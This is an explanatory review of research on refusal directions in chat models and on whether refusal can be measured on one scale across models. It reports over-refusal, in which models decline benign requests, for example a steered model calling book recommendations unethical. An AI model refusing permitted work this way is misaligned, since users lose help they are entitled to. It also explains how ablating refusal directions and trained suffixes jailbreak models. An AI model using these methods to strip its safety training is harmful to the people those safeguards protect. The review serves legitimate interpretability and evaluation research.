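# Single refusal directions in language models and the one-dimensional measurement of refusal

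## Two meanings of one-dimensional refusal

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model declines a user's request. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, but the same training can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a benign request. Two research communities study refusal. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model, while evaluators compare many models by their answers.

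Interpretability researchers and evaluators both have reasons to think of refusal as one-dimensional. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that in each of 13 open-source chat models, a single direction in the model's activations controls whether it refuses. Evaluators would like one number for each model's refusal propensity, or tendency to decline requests. Public leaderboards already publish scores that could be read this way. HELM Safety, for instance, averages five benchmarks into one score, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) notes that people commonly read it as a measurement of model safety. It matters what these scores measure because they shape pre-deployment evaluations and procurement guidelines.

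"One-dimensional" can mean that a single direction inside a model controls refusal, or that evaluators can rank models on a single refusal scale. These meanings differ more than they appear to, and whether the first supports the second depends on how they differ.

### One direction inside a model

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current chat models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. It starts out as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier layers. The list holds hundreds of numbers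 in a small model and can run to tens of thousands in a large one. The values it takes on a particular prompt are the model's activations.

Suppose a toy model's activations average (4, 3, 1) over many harmful prompts and (1, −1, 1) over many harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the difference-in-means vector, r = (3, 4, 0). Arditi and colleagues look for refusal directions among vectors of this kind. Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has the same direction and a length of one.

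The projection of an activation onto this direction measures how far the activation lies along it, and is computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. A harmful prompt with activation (4, 2, 1) has projection 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. A harmless prompt with activation (1, 0, 2) has projection 0.6. One model yields a separate projection for each prompt (strictly, for each token position of each prompt at each layer).

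Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so x becomes x + αr̂, where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the harmless activation (1, 0, 2) becomes (4, 4, 2), and its projection rises from 0.6 to 5.6, well into the range of the harmful prompts. If the direction does what researchers think it does, the model should start to refuse a harmless request.

Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. It replaces x with x − (x · r̂)r̂, where x · r̂ is the projection. The harmful activation (4, 2, 1) has projection 4, so ablation subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.4, 3.2, 0) and leaves (1.6, −1.2, 1). The projection of this new vector is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer, but they ablate at every layer and every token position so that no layer can reintroduce the component for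 later layers to use.

A refusal direction is a vector whose removal lowers refusal and whose addition raises it. The internal sense of "one-dimensional" refers to the line formed by all multiples of such a vector.

A refusal direction in this sense requires only a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak form, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, on which all or nearly all are. A direction that controls refusal can also carry other concepts. Steering along r̂ shifts the projection onto every direction that is not perpendicular to it. In the toy model, the step from (1, 0, 2) to (4, 4, 2) raises the projection onto (1, 0, 0) from 1 to 4, whatever that direction encodes. Such overlap can be unavoidable.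 *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where they cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

### One scale across many models

Evaluators start from a table in which each row is a model, each column is a prompt, and each cell records how the model responded. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built such a table from 192 chat models and 5,255 prompts across eight safety benchmarks. They write x_mj for the cell of model m and prompt j. On the harmful-request benchmarks, a 1 generally means the model refused, but on the over-refusal benchmark it means the model answered a benign request, so reading those columns as refusal propensity requires flipping them first.

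An invented table with four models and three harmful prompts, where 1 means that the model refused, shows what evaluators look for.

| | Bomb instructions | Phishing email | Copyrighted song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models A, B and C run from strictest to most lenient, and the prompts differ only in how strict a model has to be to refuse them. For these models, the number of prompts refused is enough to fill in the whole row. Model D does not fit this pattern. It has the same total as C but refuses something quite different, perhaps because its developer worried almost only about copyright. One such row proves nothing, since responses are noisy, but if a large pool contained many of them, no single number per model would describe the pool well.

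Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes this precise. It assigns each model a latent trait, a number that nobody observes directly and that analysts estimate from the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the version with two parameters per prompt, the 2PL model:

P(x_mj = 1) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Here θ_m is the trait of model m, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prompt's difficulty b_j is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of scoring 1, and its discrimination a_j measures how sharply the probability changes around that level. When a score of 1 means refusal, θ_m represents refusal propensity, and a "difficult" prompt is one that only strict models refuse.

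Suppose the phishing prompt has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5. A model with trait 1.5 refuses it with probability σ(1.5 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. A model with trait 0.5, equal to the difficulty, refuses with probability 0.5, and a model with trait −0.5 refuses with probability about 0.18. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities for the strictest and most lenient models would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the prompt would separate them much less.

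By the standard criterion, one trait is enough to explain responses to different prompts if the responses are locally independent, meaning that they are unrelated once the trait is fixed. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes the problem of latent variable analysis as a search for variables that bring this about. Suppose half the models in a pool are strict and refuse each of two prompts with probability 0.9, while the other half are lenient and refuse each with probability 0.1. Across the pool, half the models refuse each prompt. If the prompts were unrelated, a quarter of the models would refuse both. The actual share is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.41, so the two prompts look strongly related. The difference in strictness accounts for the entire relation. Among the strict models alone, the share that refuses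 both is 0.81, which is what two unrelated prompts would give.

Behavioural unidimensionality is the property that one such number per model accounts for the pattern of responses across all the prompts. It fails if, for example, models that withhold song lyrics also withhold book chapters more often than their general strictness predicts, in which case a second number is needed. Stewart and colleagues also infer from unidimensionality that two models with the same overall refusal tendency should respond alike to any given prompt, whichever company built them. They distinguish the latent dimension, an axis that analysts estimate from data, from the construct, the attribute that the test is meant to measure. One dimension could fit a pool of models well and still be something other than refusal.

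Even if a one-dimensional model fit the responses perfectly, it would not establish how far apart the language models are. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the attribute. Suppose three language models have traits 0, 1 and 2. An analyst could relabel them 0, 1 and 10, adjust each prompt's curve to match, and predict exactly the same responses. The order would stay the same but the spacing would change, because the original spacing came from the choice of the logistic curve. Borsboom (2015) writes in *What is causal about individual differences?* that latent variables give ordinal or at best interval representations, and that an ordering is typically more realistic. One-dimensionality may therefore support a ranking, but saying that one model is twice as far above the average as another requires further evidence.

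### Variation across prompts and variation across models

Arditi and colleagues study how refusal varies across prompts within one model. They compute a direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and steering with that direction or ablating it changes how the model responds. They find a new direction for each model. A refusal scale instead compares different models' responses to the same prompts, so the behavioural claim that refusal is one-dimensional concerns variation across models.

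Psychology has the same gap. Borsboom and colleagues point out that the standard measurement model, used in most research on intelligence and personality, explains why people's scores differ from one another but may not describe what happens within any one person. The assumption that the model has the same form within and between people is called local homogeneity, and it does not follow from the rest of the model.

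The assumption affects how to interpret the probability of 0.82 computed above. It could mean that this particular model would refuse the phishing prompt in 82 of 100 fresh attempts. It could also mean that 82% of the models with this trait refuse the prompt and the other 18% do not, with no randomness in any single model. Researchers can't test the first reading on people, because they would have to ask the same person the same question many times and erase their memory between attempts. They can test it on a language model by opening a new conversation for each attempt. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per cell, at a sampling temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next token and removes most of the randomness. Their table therefore provides evidence only about the second reading.

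*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies that contrast differences between people with changes in one person over time, and reports that results about differences between people usually do not generalise to the individual. For example, the five-factor model of personality describes the main ways in which people differ, but it is an open question whether the same five factors describe how one person varies from week to week. The parallel with language models is loose, because the variation within a model is across prompts rather than weeks, but it does show that applying a result from one level to the other requires separate evidence.

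The two measures also differ in whether they depend on other models. Borsboom writes that, on a scale with mean zero and standard deviation one, saying that John's intelligence factor is 1 means only that 84% of the population lies below him. His score could drop to 0 because he changed or because everybody else improved. Similarly, if evaluators refit a refusal trait scale to a pool with many stricter new models, a model's position falls even though its weights have not changed. A projection is computed from one model and one prompt, so it would be the same if no other model existed.

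There are three views on whether finding a single refusal direction inside models supports measuring their refusal behaviour on a single scale. The first is that finding such a direction in model after model is good reason to expect a single scale on which to rank them. The second is that the premise is wrong because refusal has several internal components. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), find cones of directions that can each mediate it. The third is that the number of dimensions inside a model and the number needed to compare models are separate questions, so answering one does not settle the other.

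## The case for moving from one internal direction to one refusal scale

The argument for the first view is that if every refusal in a chat model depends on one internal quantity, then models should differ mainly in how easily a request pushes that quantity to the point of refusal, and one number per model should capture the difference. Nobody appears to defend the whole argument in print, so the version below is a reconstruction. It combines a premise that interpretability researchers argue for with a conclusion that evaluators often assume.

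### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

Arditi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, first looked for a refusal circuit, the specific components of a model that produce refusals. They found only its rough outlines and turned to a simpler hypothesis, which they described in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 blog post previewing the paper. Under this hypothesis, many kinds of harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, and the model refuses once that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

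The researchers tested the hypothesis on 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), none newer than spring 2024. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute candidate directions, and another 32 of each kind to choose among the candidates.

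They took their measurements at the few tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. For each of these positions i and each layer l, they averaged the activations over the harmful training prompts to get μ(i, l) and over the harmless ones to get ν(i, l). The candidate direction is the difference-in-means vector:

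r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidate vectors, many of which may have little to do with refusal. For instance, a vector could separate harmful from harmless prompts because it encodes the mention of weapons, and changing it might have no effect on the reply.

Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among the candidates by intervening with each one and measuring the effect on the 32 validation prompts of each kind. As a quick measure of refusal, they took the probability that the reply would open with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and converted it to log-odds, so that zero means an even chance. They selected the vector whose ablation lowered this score the most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

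- Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a vector might simply encode the word "I", and removing it would block the wording of a refusal without affecting whatever led to it.

The final experiments used prompts that had not been used to find the vector. The researchers compared each unmodified model with the same model under ablation on 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, in ten categories that include fraud, malware, disinformation and privacy. They also compared the unmodified model with a version to which they added the vector, using 100 harmless instructions. They scored a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an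 AI", and used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether the replies to harmful instructions were safe.

Ablation made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and give far more unsafe answers. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused a request for five books about machine learning, saying that providing them would be unethical.

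*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, summarises the result as a direction that is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Necessary here means that the model rarely refuses harmful requests once the direction is removed, and sufficient means that adding the direction produces refusals even when the prompt is harmless. Both claims are about refusal rates and have exceptions. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the ablation, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 68% to 20%.

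The direction is also not necessarily unique. Joad and colleagues obtained similar, though not identical, steering effects from different refusal directions. Passing both tests also doesn't show what a direction encodes. According to the blog post, these vectors may represent harm or danger, or something that people cannot interpret, and are called refusal directions only for convenience.

### Objections to the experiments

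The researchers chose the vector from 160 candidates based on its performance on 32 validation prompts of each kind, so part of its success could be luck. The final tests largely address this concern, because they used new instructions and the researchers had removed training prompts that overlapped with the test sets.

Selecting the direction by intervention also strengthens the result. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* treats this as a standard that its own probe of model internals did not meet, because the probe was supported only by a correlation. Another concern is that removing any direction might disrupt a model enough to stop it refusing. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts, while ablating a random direction of matched size did not.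 This is a small reproduction on a personal website, but it provides a useful control.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the kinds of prompt. In both training and testing, the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests for something dangerous or illegal, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. A direction found from this contrast may not mediate other refusals, such as declining to reproduce song lyrics. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that, at the layer its experiments used, the projection cleanly separated harmful prompts that the model refused from benign prompts that it answered. But benign prompts that the model wrongly refused overlapped with the ones it answered, so the projection did not capture whatever made the model refuse them. Someone who wants to infer a scale from the direction could respond by limiting the scale to harmful requests,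 but it would then exclude over-refusal.

Scoring by stock phrases can miss refusals. A model that changes the subject, or answers a question about explosives with a paragraph on safety, has arguably refused, but its reply may contain none of the phrases. For harmful requests, the safety classifier makes up for this, because it would count an evasive reply as safe, so a drop in safety shows that the model complied. For harmless requests, it would count both a refusal and an answer as safe, so the evidence that adding the direction causes refusal rests on the phrases alone. That seems tolerable for an experiment that tests whether refusals appear when the researchers add the vector. It is a bigger problem for a scale, because models phrase refusals differently, and a list of phrases could make a model with an unusual style look lenient.

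In one model family, Llama 2, the effect of removing the direction depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Evaluators who wanted to infer a scale from such experiments would have to decide whether to rank models or models paired with system prompts.

None of these objections undermines the basic finding that, in the models tested, intervening on one direction strongly changes refusal of ordinary harmful requests. It is less certain how widely this holds. The thirteen models come from five families, so they are not independent cases, and the blog post states that the finding might not hold for larger models or other training methods. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) has since added some support from a different architecture. It reports a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a language model that does not use the attention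 mechanism of transformers. Amplifying that direction made the model more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around safety training), though roleplay attacks still succeeded 30% of the time.

### From a mediator to a scale

The step from this finding to a refusal scale needs three premises:

1. In each chat model, one internal quantity mediates refusal. The model's general level on this quantity is therefore a common cause of its responses to different prompts.
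2. Models differ in this general level, so their responses covary. Models that are more likely than others to refuse one prompt are also more likely to refuse the next.
3. If the general level is the only reason that the responses covary, they fit a single latent trait.

It follows that evaluators can rank models on one refusal scale, and that a model's position on it reflects its general level.

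For example, suppose the projection for prompt j in model m is s_m + h_j, where s_m is the model's general level and h_j is the amount the prompt adds. Every model refuses when its projection exceeds 4. The request for bomb instructions adds 3, the phishing email adds 1 and the song lyrics add 0. A model with a general level of 4.5 has projections of 7.5, 5.5 and 4.5, so it refuses all three requests. A model at 3.5 refuses the first two, and a model at 2 refuses only the first.

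These are the response patterns of Models A, B and C in the previous section's invented table. Model D, which refused only the song lyrics, could not exist. To refuse the lyrics, it would need a general level above 4, which would put its projection for the bomb request above 7, so it would refuse that request too. If refusal worked like this, the single mediator would explain why no rows like Model D's appear.

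Real responses are less regular. Suppose the projection also includes a random term k_j ε, where ε follows the logistic distribution and k_j determines how strongly randomness affects prompt j. The probability of refusal is then

P(refusal) = σ((s_m + h_j − 4)/k_j)

This is the 2PL model with trait θ_m = s_m − 4, difficulty b_j = −h_j and discrimination a_j = 1/k_j. If the random terms for different prompts are unrelated, the responses are also locally independent. The conclusion then follows by deduction, and the latent trait corresponds to something inside each model.

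Steering experiments give this picture some support. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and of benign prompts both rise as the steering strength increases. Copies of one model steered at different strengths are, in effect, models that differ only in s_m, so a pool of them would probably fit a single scale well.

The derivation also assumes that h_j is the same for every model evaluators compare, but these models are not copies of one another. If one developer trained its model especially hard to protect copyright, the request for song lyrics might add 5 in that model and 0 in the others. With a general level of 0, that model would refuse the lyrics request and answer the bomb request, as Model D did. Arditi and colleagues did not test this assumption because their experiments did not require comparing how much a prompt adds in different models.

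### Evidence for the first two premises

Interpretability researchers widely support the idea behind the first premise, that one direction can control a whole kind of behaviour. In a later comment on the blog post, a supervisor of the paper recalls that it was already more or less "standard wisdom" at the time that most concepts correspond to single directions. The evidence is good but not conclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the linear representation hypothesis among the field's assumptions that lack a rigorous proof, but cites successful steering and other experiments as evidence for its weaker version.

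If most concepts have directions, the finding that refusal has one should extend to new models, but it is also weaker evidence that refusal can be measured on a single scale. A model presumably has a direction for cooking too, and that alone is no reason to expect one number to summarise how models differ in their answers about food.

Some researchers go further and connect directions with traits. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its work on persona vectors describes them as patterns of activity that control a model's "character traits". According to its abstract, *Persona vectors* presents directions underlying traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and uses them to monitor changes in a model's behaviour during deployment. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes to test whether the traits of HEXACO, a six-factor model of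 human personality, correspond to directions. Its method compares activations on prompts that elicit a trait strongly with those on prompts that elicit it weakly.

This comes close to the first premise, but a "trait" in these studies varies between prompts or conversations within one model, whereas the trait on a refusal scale varies between models.

Evidence for the second premise has to come from comparisons between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used a logistic regression to predict over-refusal from the model, the task, the wording of the prompt and the persona assigned in the prompt. The choice of model mattered most. Two Qwen models had coefficients of about −19 relative to a Llama 2 model. Other things being equal, their odds of refusal were less than one hundred-millionth of the Llama 2 model's, which suggests that they hardly ever refused.

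The result shows that models differ greatly in how often they refuse, and general differences of this size would make responses covary, as the premise requires. It doesn't show whether models also differ in what they refuse, because a regression with one coefficient per model assumes that a model's strictness shifts the odds of refusal equally for every task.

Another difficulty is that some recorded refusals come from the provider's filters, which can block a request before the model answers or withhold the answer afterwards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these blocks from refusals that the model writes. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of benign prompts that look harmful, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for almost three quarters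 of the apparent over-refusal, and no direction in the model's residual stream could be the common cause of those blocks. Evaluators can solve this problem by counting only refusals that the model writes, provided that the provider's interface shows which ones those are.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether an internal measurement tracks differences between models in a behaviour other than refusal. The models' answers reproduce, in exaggerated form, the statistical structure of psychological test data from a sample of Taiwanese students. Across 14 models, a measure of how the middle layers represent this structure had a correlation of 0.68 with the degree of exaggeration, and controlling for model size barely changed the figure. An internal measurement can therefore carry information about how models differ, but the correlation does not show that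 either measure is one-dimensional.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared internal and behavioural dimensions more directly, with a less favourable result. It used 24 fine-tuned versions of one base model, each trained toward a different trait, one of which was refusal of harmful requests, and measured how far training had shifted each version's average activations on 50 neutral prompts. Separately, it reduced the behavioural results to six factors using factor analysis, which groups traits whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

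Only one of the six, empathy, reappeared as an axis of variation in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. After the researchers removed a shift common to all the versions, traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. The study covers only one small base model, and a neutral prompt may not activate the features that matter when a model faces a harmful request. It therefore doesn't refute the argument for refusal, but it does show that a dimension in behaviour need not match a dimension in activations, even among models with the same origin.

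### Evaluators who assume a single trait

The third premise requires that nothing besides the general level makes the responses covary, so positive correlations alone don't show that responses fit one trait. Suppose a benchmark has three prompts about drugs and three about copyright. Across models, responses to prompts on the same topic have a correlation of 0.6, and responses to prompts on different topics have a correlation of 0.3. All the correlations are positive, but in a standard one-factor model, a trait that produced 0.6 within each topic would also produce 0.6 between them, so the pattern requires a second dimension.

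Evaluators often assume a single trait without citing a common cause to justify it. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fit the 2PL model separately to six safety benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 language models for each. They call the trait "latent safety ability". The assumption works well for their purpose, which is to make evaluation more efficient. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, their procedure chooses each prompt based on the language model's previous responses. After six prompts, the resulting ranking of language models correlates at 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark.

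Spagliardi and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the model fits. Its ability estimates rank the language models almost exactly as the plain share of safe responses does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. For each prompt, the predicted share of safe responses is also close to the observed share.

Neither check would reliably reveal a second dimension. In this estimation method, a model's responses affect its estimated ability only through Σ a_j x_j, a count of safe responses weighted by each prompt's discrimination. A weighted count usually ranks models much as a plain count does, whether the prompts measure one thing or several. The check on individual prompts compares averages over all the models, and the fitting procedure can match those averages by adjusting each prompt's difficulty.

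Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts concern violence and half concern copyright, and all of them have equal discrimination. One model refuses 90% of the requests about violence and 10% of those about copyright, while another refuses half of each. Both refuse the same total number, so they receive the same estimated ability even though they behave very differently. The fitted abilities would still agree with the plain scores.

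Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait. A model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material the model processes. They also regard validation across benchmarks as ill-posed, because different benchmarks target different harms.

The six benchmarks do not all measure refusal. In one of them, the biology part of WMDP, models answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model could score as safe because it knows little biology.

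## The case that refusal has several internal components

The argument for a single refusal scale assumes that one internal quantity mediates refusal in each chat model. Several studies have since found more than one direction that affects refusal. If refusal has several components, a model's general level on one of them may not be the common cause of all its refusals, and the derivation of the 2PL model loses its premise of a single mediator.

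### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from average activations and then tested which of them controlled refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that pass the tests. They require two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: the probability of refusal rises steadily as more of the direction is added to the activations.
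- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless prompts stays the same.

They turned these properties into a training objective. They started with a random vector and optimised it, leaving the model unchanged, so that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. A third term in the objective penalised any change that ablation caused on harmless prompts. Across seven models with roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, ablating the optimised direction gave attack success rates of 54% to 80% on JailbreakBench, as scored by a judge model. The difference-in-means direction did about equally well, and the unmodified models scored below 10%.

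The researchers then looked for whole regions of working directions. Given N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length one, a cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

For example, if b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone is the quarter-plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8, 0), the toy refusal direction from the first section. The cone excludes negative multiples of either vector because they would push the model away from refusing.

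Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that random directions from inside the cone would also have both properties. They then drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But in the Qwen 2.5 models, especially the smaller ones, the least effective directions became much worse as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

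A cone shows that the difference-in-means direction is not the only one that controls refusal, but not whether the directions work through different mechanisms. Even perpendicular directions may share a mechanism. If an activation is (3, 3), ablating (1, 0) gives (0, 3). The projection onto (0, 1) is still 3, so the two directions don't interfere at this layer. But if a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, the earlier ablation will make the projection onto (0, 1) smaller after that layer.

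In one experiment, researchers trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful prompts and tracked the other through the layers. In the later layers, ablating one direction weakened the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer examined. They added this requirement to the training objective and found several refusal directions that were close to independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but all did better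 than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together gave a higher rate than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

Optimisation can find directions that the model never uses on real prompts. To check for this, the researchers trained suffixes, strings of text appended to a harmful prompt, to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes suppressed it, so text alone can change the model's activations along that direction. They also jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction.

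Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. They trained every direction to produce the same target answers and refusals, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The search could find several ways of producing one kind of refusal, but it was not designed to discover whether a model refuses a request for malware and a request for legal advice by different means.

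### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, as in "Why did you hit me?". Another two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last contrasts unsafe prompts with benign prompts that resemble them.

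Each direction is a difference-in-means vector computed from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and fell to about −0.06 for incomplete requests and the unsafe prompts with benign lookalikes. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

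The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and missing information. Subject matter does not seem to separate them, since every category covered many topics. Joad and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In four of six cases, steering with the direction rebuilt from the new prompts shifted Gemma's stated reasons for refusing towards the new kind.

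Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.5 still means these directions have a lot in common. Some of the resemblance may be an artefact, because ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting averages taken from the same pool of benign prompts.

Over-refusal is the most distinct case. The appendix compares two contrasts in Gemma. The first is between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones, and the second is between refused benign prompts and answered benign ones. If the usual direction tracked refusal in general, the two contrasts should give similar directions, since both compare refusals with answers, but their average similarity was only about 0.10. The second contrast gave less stable directions, but not nearly unstable enough to explain such a low similarity. *Over-Refusal and Representation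 Subspaces* similarly found that wrongly refused benign prompts barely stood out along the ordinary refusal direction.

### Do all the directions turn one knob?

Despite these differences, Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like a single control knob when used for steering. Their main evidence comes from 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign. Steering Gemma at a strength of 100 along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Most directions did the same in Llama and Qwen, but the one for incomplete requests was much weaker.

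At such strengths, the directions would look nearly the same even if they differed, because a model that refuses almost everything scores near 100% on both measures. The appendix's results at weaker strengths are more informative. The table below covers four of the directions in Gemma, and each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of benign prompts refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
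|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Unsupported requests | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

At strength 30, the two clusters separate completely. The four directions for missing abilities or information led Gemma to refuse 38% to 40% of benign prompts, while the other seven led it to refuse 56% to 82%. The directions are therefore not interchangeable at equal strength, but they might still produce the same changes in behavior at different rates as strength increases. We can't tell from Gemma's figures, because its refusal rate on harmful prompts is already close to the ceiling at strength 10.

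Llama's weaker strengths leave more room. Without steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the benign ones. At strength 1, the direction for crimes raised these figures to 60% and 31%, while the direction for incomplete requests raised them only to 46% and 30%. But the crime direction at half that strength also gave 46% and 30%. The other directions follow roughly the same path, within the few percentage points that 100 prompts of each kind can resolve. That supports a version of the one-knob reading in which the directions need different strengths but trade refusal against over-refusal at a similar rate. (The starting points are less certain than they should be. Joad and colleagues state that unsteered models refuse half of each group by construction, which does not match Llama's figures.)

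These results are also totals, which can hide differences between prompts, as they could in the checks on latent safety ability. To show that the directions act as one knob, a study would need to show that they affect the same prompts in roughly the same order.

The wording of the refusals did differ by direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing if it was steered along the direction for treating it as a person, and that it did not understand if it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. In Gemma, every refusal under the first direction cited the model's nature or limits, 76% of those under the second treated the request as unclear, and 88% of those under the direction for crimes appealed to safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the first direction mostly produced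 appeals to safety.

Joad and colleagues counted refusals with WildGuard, a classifier that matched human annotators on 96% of the replies the annotators agreed on. On disputed replies, it tended to count requests for clarification as refusals. If "Tell me more" and "I won't help with that" are both counted as refusals, some of the apparent similarity comes from the scoring. This may be acceptable to an evaluator who cares only whether the user got an answer, but it is unsuitable for measuring unwillingness.

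### What ablation removes

The effects of ablation varied more than those of steering. Joad and colleagues collected prompts that each model normally refused from all 11 categories, ablated one single-category direction at a time, and measured the share of prompts that the model no longer refused. In Gemma, that share was 14% for the crimes direction and 4% or less for each of the other ten. In Llama, it ranged from 14% to 39%. In Qwen, it was no more than 12.5% for eight directions and between about half and three quarters for the other three.

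A pooled direction did far better. In their main results, Joad and colleagues say they built it from prompts taken in rotation from all 11 categories, and report that it flipped 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. They infer that different kinds of refusal share a substantial common component but do not reduce to a single direction.

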